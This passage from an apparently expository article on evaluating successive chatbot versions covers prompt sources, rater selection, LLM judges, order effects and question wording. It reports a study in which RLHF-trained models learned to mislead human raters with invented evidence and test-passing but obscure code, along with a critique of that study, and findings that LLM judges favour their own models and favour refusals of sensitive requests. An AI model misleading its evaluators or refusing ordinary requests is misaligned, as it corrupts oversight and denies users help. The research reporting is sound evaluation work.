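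Voters can also miss a loss of accuracy. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to Arena's maths prompts, and found that when exactly one of the two answers was correct, voters chose the correct one only 74% of the time. Evaluators should include some prompts with known answers in a preference test and score those separately for correctness.

### Where the prompts come from

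Experts can write a fixed set of prompts for testing every new version. Such a set can cover rare but important requests, and its writers usually know what a good answer contains. Careful writing may be one reason why Huang and colleagues found rankings from MT-bench, a small set of questions written by researchers, more stable than Arena's. But the prompts experts write may be very different from what users type. A set that a developer uses for every release also becomes less useful over time, even if nobody trains on it directly, because the developer keeps the changes that score well on it. A narrow set is fine for a narrow question, but the result applies only to prompts of that kind. For example, the data company Surge AI compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 using prompts chosen to bring out personality.

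On Arena, raters write their own prompts. The French government runs a similar site, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and visitors used its suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries. People who write their own prompts know what they meant to ask, and developers can't prepare for every question in advance. But someone who visits a site to compare chatbots may ask different things from someone who needs help. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 Arena prompts that were only a greeting, and 205 that asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The topics also depend on who visits. Science, technology and education account for 32% of compar:IA's prompts, perhaps because schools and universities use it heavily.

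An invented mix can change over time as well. Arena reported a substantial increase in hard prompts in its data up to July 2025.

Logged traffic is the best guide to what users ask, and a random sample of it includes each kind of request in proportion to how often users make it. But users who learned that the old version was bad at spreadsheets stopped asking about them, so the log contains few requests that could reveal an improvement there. Raters who didn't write the prompt have to guess what its author wanted. Developers also have to protect privacy, and removing every conversation with personal details will remove many of the medical and legal ones.

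A sensible developer tests on both a random sample of traffic and expert-written prompts for rare, serious cases, and reports the two sets of results separately. The developer can add prompts from user complaints, but these are a biased sample and don't belong in the average.

### Easy prompts and filters for hard ones

Many requests are so easy that both versions handle them equally well, but raters often pick a winner anyway. Arena voters did so 79% of the time when the prompt was only a greeting, and 56% of the time when both answers to a maths problem were correct. Such votes are either arbitrary or based on style, so they pull the result towards 50% or towards the version with the more popular style. If 60% of the decided comparisons are on easy prompts, which split evenly, and the new version wins 60% of the rest, its overall win rate is only 54%.

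Removing easy prompts makes real differences in ability easier to detect. In April 2024, LMSYS (2024) released Arena-Hard, a fixed set of difficult Arena prompts judged by an LLM instead of human voters. It separated models much more clearly than MT-bench, and its results agreed with Arena's English-language ranking 89.1% of the time. A month later, LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced a separate ranking for hard prompts, in which Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B.

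By 2025 that filter was no longer very selective, since 37% of prompts counted as hard, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. In November of that year the site added Arena Expert, which keeps only the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific and demanding questions, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost tied on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465. On expert prompts they scored 1,545 and 1,440, a gap that implies Opus would win about 65% of the time. Grok 4.1 scored 25 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, while its predecessor, Grok 4, scored 22 points higher, so a comparison of the two would favour the newer version more on general prompts. The expert filter may also select different people, so the prompts may not account for the whole change.

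A result from filtered prompts doesn't describe ordinary use. In the example above, a test with only hard prompts would give the new version 60%, although users would prefer it only 54% of the time. If the evaluator chooses hard prompts by taking the ones the old version has just failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the new version will look better even if it is identical. It is safer to choose hard prompts by their content, or by how other models did on them.

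### Long conversations

A test of single questions will miss faults that appear only later in a session, such as Claude Code's deletion bug. Small differences can also accumulate. If one version makes a serious mistake on 1% of turns and another on 2%, a rater who sees single replies will hardly notice the difference. Over 50 turns, if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 39% for the first version and 64% for the second.

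The simplest way to test a later turn is to give both versions the same logged conversation and compare their next replies. But the old version wrote its side of that conversation, so the new one has to continue from answers it might never have given. Letting raters hold a full conversation with each version avoids this. On compar:IA, visitors can send each message to both models and vote on the conversation as a whole. Full conversations take longer, though, and a shared message that follows up one model's answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's.

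### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

A chatbot usually gives a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so one answer may be unrepresentative. Suppose the new version answers a certain kind of prompt well 90% of the time and the old version 60% of the time. If evaluators compare one answer from each, there is a 6% chance that the old version's answer is good and the new version's is bad. In a set of 200 such prompts, about 12 would look like regressions, even though the new version is more likely to answer each one well. The same problem appears in Cacioli's data. Comparing single answers from Llama 3 and 3.1 missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the questions it marked as changed had not reliably changed.

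The evaluator should collect several answers per prompt from each version, using the sampling settings that users get. Setting the randomness to zero makes an answer easier to repeat, but that answer may not be typical of what users see.

More answers can't make up for too few prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the uncertainty due to the choice of questions from the uncertainty due to the model's varying answers. For N prompts with K answers each, the squared standard error of the difference between two versions is

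(V_prompts + V_answers / K) / N.

V_prompts measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, and V_answers measures how much the result on a single prompt varies between attempts. A larger K reduces only the second term. An evaluator who collected a thousand answers to each of 20 prompts would learn a lot about how the versions compare on those prompts but still little about how they compare on others.

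On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from variation in the answers. If it is exactly half, V_answers is four times V_prompts, and collecting four answers per prompt instead of one reduces the total standard error by 37%. HumanEval has only 164 problems. If two models each answer every problem once, and the evaluator ignores that the problems were the same, their scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The 1.2-point gain that Sheng and Lu measured on HumanEval from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 would still be too small to detect.

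Wang's examples use automatic marking, where another answer takes little extra work, but in a preference test someone has to read each pair. If the evaluator can collect 1,000 judgements and has plenty of prompts, the formula favours 1,000 prompts with one pair each over 200 prompts with five, because increasing N helps more than increasing K. Repeated answers are worth collecting when good prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know whether answers to a particular prompt have got worse. They add no rating work when several people will judge the same prompt anyway, since each can see a new pair of answers. On prompts used to measure inter-rater agreement, however, everyone has to see the same pair.

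## Choosing who rates

Two groups of people can read the same pairs of answers and reach opposite verdicts, so an evaluator has to decide whose verdict matters. Most raters come from one of four groups.

| Raters | Question they can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a site such as Arena | Which answer do people like on requests they wrote themselves? | Nobody pays them to take care, and they may differ from the product's users |
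| Paid crowd workers | Which answer do general readers like on prompts the evaluator chose? | They have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, and rushing can raise their hourly pay |
| Domain experts | Which answer is correct, complete and fit for professional use? | They are scarce and expensive |
| The product's own users | Did the answer seem to help with a real task? | They often can't tell when it is false |

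A crowd worker can usually judge whether a recipe is easy to follow, but not whether a contract clause is enforceable. Training can matter even where everyone seems qualified. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings of empathy with those of experts. The median agreement between the groups was a kappa of 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher marks. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance alone would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

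### How well experts judge

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, for their study of legal work. Eleven worked at large law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI supplied the other 40. The researchers created three levels of quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as precision and depth. In 1,530 pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the output that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That output scored higher on the checklist only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes to score one output with a checklist.

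A lawyer who picks the intended winner only two times in three is not very reliable alone, but pooling the lawyers' judgements gave rankings close to the intended order. Each pair of quality levels on each task received 17 judgements on average. If every lawyer is right two times in three and their mistakes are independent, the majority view among 17 lawyers is right more than nine times in ten.

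A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices on the same task and quality levels 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually read different examples of each quality level, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the texts. The overall result of 66.9% did not depend heavily on any one lawyer, since leaving out each in turn gave results between 66.1% and 67.5%.

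The better outputs were usually longer, which may explain part of the lawyers' preference. Two minutes is too short to check the citations in a legal memo, and Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts. Experts chosen for their ability to find mistakes need time to look for them.

OpenAI gave its experts much more time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between two experts was still only 70.8%, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. That figure isn't directly comparable with the lawyers' 66.2%, but in both studies a single expert's verdict is weak evidence. Collecting more verdicts takes a long time. *GDPval* used nine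 comparisons for each of 220 tasks, which at an hour each would take almost 2,000 hours per model, though experts could save time by ranking several pieces of work together.

Physicians often disagree too. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, they decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion, such as advising emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They agreed in the other 77.5%, but two people who ticked "met" at random 77% of the time, as often as the physicians did, would agree in about 65% of cases. In a Japanese adaptation of the test, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51.

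Finding better physicians would hardly have reduced the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outliers reduced the rate of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An evaluator can therefore reduce disagreement a little by adding missing details, such as the patient's age, but the prompt will then be clearer than what many users type.

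Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly because quality was measured by the physicians' own votes. Experts in *GDPval* similarly agreed more about work from weaker models, which they could more easily tell apart from a professional's. Both results suggest that experts will agree less when comparing two successive versions of a good model.

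### When experts and general readers prefer opposite texts

Sometimes more raters won't help, because two groups want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduate-trained writers and AI models imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers trained in top US creative writing programmes and 516 general readers with college degrees compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

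When the models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the trained readers chose the AI's writing as better only about 27% of the time, while the general readers chose it about 57% of the time. (The paper gives these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. They look more extreme because each divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds.)

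The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers' kappa was only 0.08. The general readers still seem to have been paying attention, because careless clicking would have left them at 50%, and they favoured the AI across 2,850 judgements. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often praised writing that flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that experts and non-experts look for different things in creative writing, with non-experts favouring rich language that is still easy to read. These are real merits, and a reader who values them hasn't made a mistake.

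The trained readers have their own bias, because they also wrote the human passages. They never judged their own work, but they may share their classmates' taste. Their judgments are the better guide for a literary magazine, but a company that sells light fiction would probably learn more from the general readers.

The two groups can agree more about a change than about a single text. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each of 30 authors' complete works. The trained readers then chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Both percentages were higher than in the first test, so both groups would probably have called fine-tuning an improvement. The comparison is indirect, because nobody judged prompted and fine-tuned passages side by side, and the first test included other models and more authors.

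An average across two groups of raters can fail to describe either group. Suppose 80% of a writing app's customers resemble the general readers and 20% resemble the trained ones. If a new version wins 57% of comparisons in the first group and 27% in the second, its overall win rate is 51%. A developer who sees only that number will conclude that hardly anyone minds the change, although one customer in five belongs to a group that strongly prefers the old version. Reporting each group separately avoids this mistake, and the developer could then let professional writers keep the old style.

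Groups of raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because one group has missed an error. If patients prefer a warmer explanation and physicians a shorter one, both preferences count, but only the physicians' verdict should count when patients prefer an answer with the wrong dose.

### Why non-experts miss a loss of accuracy

Raters can only penalise an error that they notice. Suppose that a new version has lost correct answers on a share r of prompts, and that the two versions are otherwise equally good. If q is the chance that a rater still prefers the new version where it is wrong, and there are no ties,

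win rate = 50% + r × (q − 50%).

If r is 10%, experts who catch every error give the new version a win rate of 45%. Arena's voters, who picked the correct maths answer 74% of the time, would give it 47.6%. Raters who can't tell which answer is correct give it 50%, so the results don't show the regression. If the wrong answers also sound more confident and raters choose them 60% of the time, the new version wins with 51%, though it is less accurate.

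*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators who checked medical answers for factual errors were likely to miss errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. If most raters miss an error, a majority vote won't reveal it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make this worse. It compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. In one test, thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, using the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In a second test, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

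| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, signal made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, signal from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When arguing for a wrong answer, the untrained reading model often contradicted itself, while the trained one stayed consistent and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote. The raters made an effort to judge correctly. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts, and the raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

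*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious faults in the code behind the experiment. During training, the reading model was given passages cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the program that scored its answers was never given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes, using full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The original result therefore also depended on details of the set-up other than the shortened passages.

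Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training usually has this effect, but not the finding that experienced readers with three minutes each accepted far more wrong answers from one version than from another. That difference could have looked like progress in a preference test.

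A developer can send experts only the pairs in which the two versions disagree about a fact and leave the rest to general readers, since hiring experts for every comparison would be wasteful.

### Careless raters and how to catch them

Some raters click without reading. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much this matters by replacing 10% of 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. It treated the ranking from the original votes as correct. Of the three models it tracked, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. Together, the three models appeared in under 10% of the votes, which made their ranks easier to disturb. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

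A comparison of two versions withstands random votes better than a long ranking does. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%. The better version will usually still come out ahead, but if the two versions are close, the evaluator needs about 23% more votes to be equally sure of the result. Careless raters do more damage when they follow a habit. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it adds a vote for whichever version writes more.

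Among paid workers, the share of random answers can be much higher than 10%. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined the political statements that crowd workers had misjudged most when checking them. Noisy answers made up 27 of 186 judgements in the first batch and 166 of 220 in the fourth, where they caused almost all the errors.

Evaluators can mix three kinds of test item in with the real ones. One is the attention check, an instruction hidden in the material, such as "choose the left answer here". Someone who clicks at random between two buttons passes one check half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time. These checks catch raters who don't read the material, but not those who read carefully and still can't judge the answers.

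In an identical-answer pair, both sides show the same text, so the right verdict is a tie. A rater who keeps naming a winner is either guessing or inventing differences. If the form doesn't allow ties, the evaluator can't use the pair to judge an individual rater, but can still check whether the group picks one side more often.

A known-answer item tests whether raters can find the kind of error that matters. *DeepFact* (2026) used such items to test PhD-level specialists who were checking AI-written research reports. The researchers took real sentences from the reports and introduced an error, such as a citation to the wrong source or a conclusion broader than the evidence. They also included correct claims, which penalised anyone who rejected everything. For a version comparison, the evaluator can pair a sound answer with a copy that contains one planted mistake. The mistakes should be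 about as subtle as the ones the new version might make, or everyone will pass. Ten items are too few for a strict test, because someone who guesses will get eight or more right about 5% of the time.

Removing raters who often disagree with the others can remove careful people. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to assess answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across different aspects of the answers, so careful raters can look as inconsistent as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons, which makes careless votes easier to find and may encourage people to think before they vote. Chakrabarty and colleagues required raters to write two or three sentences with every choice.

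The evaluator should set the pass mark for any check on raters before seeing who voted for which version. Otherwise it is too easy to find fault with raters who disliked the update.

A public site has less control over who rates. Arena limits daily votes from each internet address and tries to block bots, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these measures are aimed at bots more than at careless people. They don't always stop bots either. In October 2024 the researchers used a program to submit 100 prompts and vote "tie" each time, so as not to distort the ranking.

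### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, can compare thousands of pairs of responses overnight. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith tested three LLM judges in March 2026 on 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. They left out prompts with one correct answer, so the results concern preference rather than accuracy.

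| Judge | Agreement with people | Average agreement with the other two judges | Chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

On some tasks, 70% agreement is not much worse than the agreement between two people. In *GDPval*, an automated judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, an open model, Gemma 4 31B, matched individual physicians' decisions slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement).

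But an LLM judge can agree with individual people as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor replacement for a group. People have different biases, many of which cancel out when an evaluator pools their votes. An LLM judge applies the same biases to every pair, so collecting more judgements from it won't remove them. A panel of several models may not help much either, since the three judges agreed with each other far more than with people.

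That shared taste can differ greatly from what people want. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the judges were more likely than people to favour a refusal over an answer to a sensitive request. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time. That is worse than chance, so either its preferences were nearly the reverse of theirs or something went wrong when the researchers matched up the verdicts. On the academic questions, the judge favoured long, formal replies, while the users preferred short, informal ones.

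A developer should be especially careful about using its own model as the judge. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, and the GPT-5-based judge in *GDPval* agreed less with the experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Some of this bias should cancel out when both versions come from the same company, but the judge may still favour the version whose writing is more like its own.

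Order affects LLM judges too. In the human data, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time because the order was random, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found the opposite bias in GPT-4o Mini, which usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. Since the direction varies between models, an evaluator can't apply one standard correction and should run every pair in both orders. Yagubyan also had two small, older OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The order of the answers varied between trials, which may explain some of these reversals.

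An LLM judge is safest for screening a large set of answers, once the evaluator has checked its verdicts against those of the people it is replacing. That check has to use answers from the versions being tested. On the legal tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the mean correlation with the lawyers' rankings was only 0.375 for GPT-5.4 but 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily match human raters more closely.

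The same judge also has to rate both versions. Although Gemma matched individual physicians well, it scored one model 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench test than OpenAI had with a different judge, and 6.4 points lower on another part of the test. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but an evaluator who changed judges between releases could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement or a regression.

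## Showing the answers: order, labels, speed and the question asked

The same raters can judge the same answers differently if the evaluator changes how the answers are displayed. The evaluator decides which answer comes first, whether model names are visible, how long raters wait, which buttons they can press and what question they are asked. Some of these choices can shift a win rate by more than the difference between two successive versions.

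### How much order matters to people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five paid annotators compare two answers to each prompt. The annotators preferred the second answer on 41.6% of prompts and the first on 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Pairs in which one answer was rated only "slightly better" accounted for 3.7 of those points, as one would expect if order affects close judgments. But Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case the annotators may have been right to prefer them.

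More recent datasets don't settle whether order affects people's choices. The human votes that Wedgwood and colleagues used split evenly between the two positions, but the researchers assigned those positions at random after people had voted, which gives a result near 50% however biased the voters were. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, the correct answer was usually the second one that the human annotators saw, so their choices mix accuracy with any order effect.

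In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) randomised the order of human-written answers to questions about English and asked paid workers to pick the most correct of two or eight. With two answers, the workers leaned towards the second, but with eight they leaned towards the top of the list. When the researchers then sorted the answers by made-up popularity scores, the lean with two answers reversed, and workers chose the top one 58% of the time.

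Burghardt and colleagues also studied a real change on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Until August 2009 it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and then it switched to random order. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% under the old order and about 35% under the random one. The effect grew with the number of answers, so these figures are a poor guide to comparisons of just two.

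Even with two answers, the effect can be large. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code completions, one above the other, in random order. Users pressed Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and they chose the top one 86% of the time. The easier keystroke may explain part of this, but users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion, so Chi and colleagues doubt that they were pressing Tab automatically. Some may have assumed that the better suggestion came first, as a programmer did in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of a similar tool. Others may have accepted the first completion that looked good enough.

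For chat answers shown in pairs, an order effect of a few points seems a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence, and it could favor either position. An interface that makes one answer easier to choose, or seems to rank the answers, can have a much larger effect.

### Correcting for order

A position bias of even a few points can produce a false winner. Suppose two versions are equally good, there are no ties, and the new version always appears second. If the second position gets 5.1 points more of the vote, the new version wins by about 52.5% to 47.5%. With 5,000 votes, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 10,000, so the evaluator would be confident in an improvement that doesn't exist.

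The remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each version equally often in each position. If W₁ is the new version's win rate when it appears first and W₂ is its win rate when it appears second, then

preference for the new version = (W₁ + W₂) / 2

advantage of the second position = (W₂ − W₁) / 2.

If the new version wins 50% of comparisons when it appears first and 56% when it appears second, its average win rate is 53%, and appearing second adds 3 points to that rate. Choosing the order at random for each comparison usually puts each version first about half the time. When it doesn't, the evaluator should still average the two win rates rather than pool the votes. If the new version had appeared second in 70% of these comparisons, pooling would have given it 54.2% instead of 53%.

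Counterbalancing removes the average bias but not the effect of order on single votes. In one test of an LLM judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the average order bias was only 0.3 percentage points, but swapping the two statements reversed 8.5% of the judge's verdicts. When human raters would have picked whichever answer came second, their votes add only noise to a balanced test, because they split evenly between the versions, as careless votes do. An evaluator who wants to know whether answers to one particular prompt have got worse therefore needs verdicts in both orders. These should come from different raters, since a person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first verdict.

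When the order effect is very strong, the average also understates the difference between versions. Suppose a version would win 60% of comparisons if order had no effect, but the interface favors the top position so strongly that it wins 86% of the time between equal versions. If position acts like a bonus added to the score in the Bradley–Terry model, the better version wins about 90% of the time at the top and 20% at the bottom. The average is 55%, so it still comes out ahead, but by half as much as it should.

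Chi and colleagues fitted their ranking without a term for position. This may be one reason their scores imply that the best of their ten models would beat the worst only about 55% of the time. Adding the term would correct the estimate, but an evaluator would still need roughly twice as many votes as with no order effect, because so many votes depend on position.

### Visible names and recognisable styles

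Labels can change people's opinions of a chatbot even when the model is the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups, with one, for example, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

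A label can also raise expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people an AI was helping them with word puzzles when there was none. The participants expected to do better, and still thought so after working on the puzzles.

People can take similar hints from model names, since most can guess that "Pro" is supposed to be better than "mini". In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between a large model and a small one. Those who picked the "eco-friendly" small model reported lower quality and satisfaction. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but the two groups may have differed from the start because people chose their own model.

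Hiding the names is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee blinding. If an answer mentions the company that made the model, the evaluator can discard the pair, but a familiar style is harder to deal with. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked answers to medical questions, including answers from their own models. They favoured their own even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. The judges were probably responding to features of the text, such as style or formatting. People may notice such features too, especially if they have used the old version every day for a year. Arena and compar:IA also reveal the names after each vote, which gives regular visitors practice in recognising each model's style.

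An evaluator can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which version wrote which answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. A higher score may mean that raters recognised the versions, or only that they assumed the answer they liked came from the newer one. Asking raters how they could tell helps to separate these explanations. A reply such as "it always starts by praising the question" suggests that the rater recognised the style, while a rater who says "it was better" may have guessed from preference.

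### Speed and opening lines

A version that reasons for longer before answering will usually be slower, and the wait may affect how people judge its answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a GPT-4o assistant for writing and advice tasks, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. People often took the delay as a sign that the model was deliberating, though the longer waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability.

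In spoken conversation, a delay may have the opposite effect. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that slower replies made virtual characters seem less competent. Of its 54 participants, 31 favoured the agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, the shortest delay. So an evaluator can't assume that the faster version has an advantage and can't correct for speed with a fixed number of points.

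Evaluators who want to compare only the answers can generate both in advance and show them at the same moment. Chi and colleagues held back each pair of completions until both were ready. Slower models still did slightly worse, though the margin of error included no effect. Since users couldn't see which completion had taken longer, the slower models may have written less popular code. Slow pairs also got fewer votes because users were less likely to accept either completion, and those votes may have come from more patient people.

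To learn whether customers will accept a slower version that gives better answers, the developer should leave the delays in. An A/B test suits this question better than a side-by-side vote, because each user experiences only one version's speed.

The first few lines of an answer may also influence raters more than the rest. Termignon and colleagues list this among the possible biases on compar:IA, but they didn't measure it, and the study they cite examined models trained to predict preferences, not human raters. Page layout can still create this effect. If each answer sits in a box that shows only its first ten lines, raters who don't scroll compare only those lines. The evaluator can show both answers in full or record whether raters reached the end.

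### Whether to allow ties

Wang and colleagues did not let annotators choose a tie, to make them look harder for small differences. Even when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the combined verdict favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that comparisons can detect differences that scores miss. That is plausible, but luck could account for some of these verdicts, because they combined only the three most similar judgements on each prompt. If five people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three will always agree.

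Forcing a choice can also weaken the evidence. Take the earlier example of 330 wins, 270 losses and 400 ties. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large only about 1.4% of the time. Without a tie button, raters who see no difference have to guess. If their 400 guesses split evenly, the result is 530 to 470. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. But forcing a choice can help if raters have a slight preference that they would otherwise record as a tie. If 55% of those 400 choices favored the new version, the result would be 550 to 450, which is stronger evidence than the original result.

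For most version comparisons, a tie button is the better choice, because the developer also needs to know how often people notice any difference. "About the same" and "I can't tell" should be separate options, since someone who can't judge two contract clauses has not found them equally good. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A developer that adds or removes such a button between releases should therefore not compare the two sets of results.

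### What the question asks

Raters also need to know what "better" means. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a plan to open a café. One answer is encouraging, and the other points out that the rent is higher than the expected income. A rater might prefer to receive the first and still recognise that the second is more accurate.

| Question | What the votes measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
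| Which answer is better? | An overall judgement | Each rater decides how much accuracy, clarity and tone matter |
| Which would you rather receive? | Personal preference | A pleasant wrong answer can win |
| Which is more accurate? | Perceived accuracy | Raters who can't check the facts have to guess |

More specific words can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same raters again won't reveal the problem, because each can apply a different meaning consistently. The evaluator can define the term in the instructions and ask a few raters to explain their choices before the main test.

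Different questions can produce the same winner. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people pairs of replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Both replies said the user was in the wrong, but a model had rewritten one to show more understanding of the user's point of view. Participants rated the quality of each reply, then said which one the user would be more likely to listen to and whose author they would rather ask for advice. On average, they favoured the more understanding reply on all three questions.

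This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people answered all three questions in a row, so a general liking for one reply could have influenced every answer. Both replies also reached the same conclusion, so participants never had to choose between a pleasant reply and a correct one.

A cleaner test would give each question to a different random group. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used this design for choices between two paths through a task. One group was asked which path reflected better decision-making, and another was asked which had better immediate outcomes. A sensible decision can turn out badly, so the two questions can have opposite correct answers for the same pair.

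Evaluators should ask raters the question that matches the decision to be made and report its exact wording with the result. If accuracy and appeal both matter, separate groups can judge them, with the accuracy group made up of people who can check the facts. The report can then show that a version won on appeal and lost on accuracy, instead of combining the two into one misleading average.

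## Separating length, formatting and tone from quality

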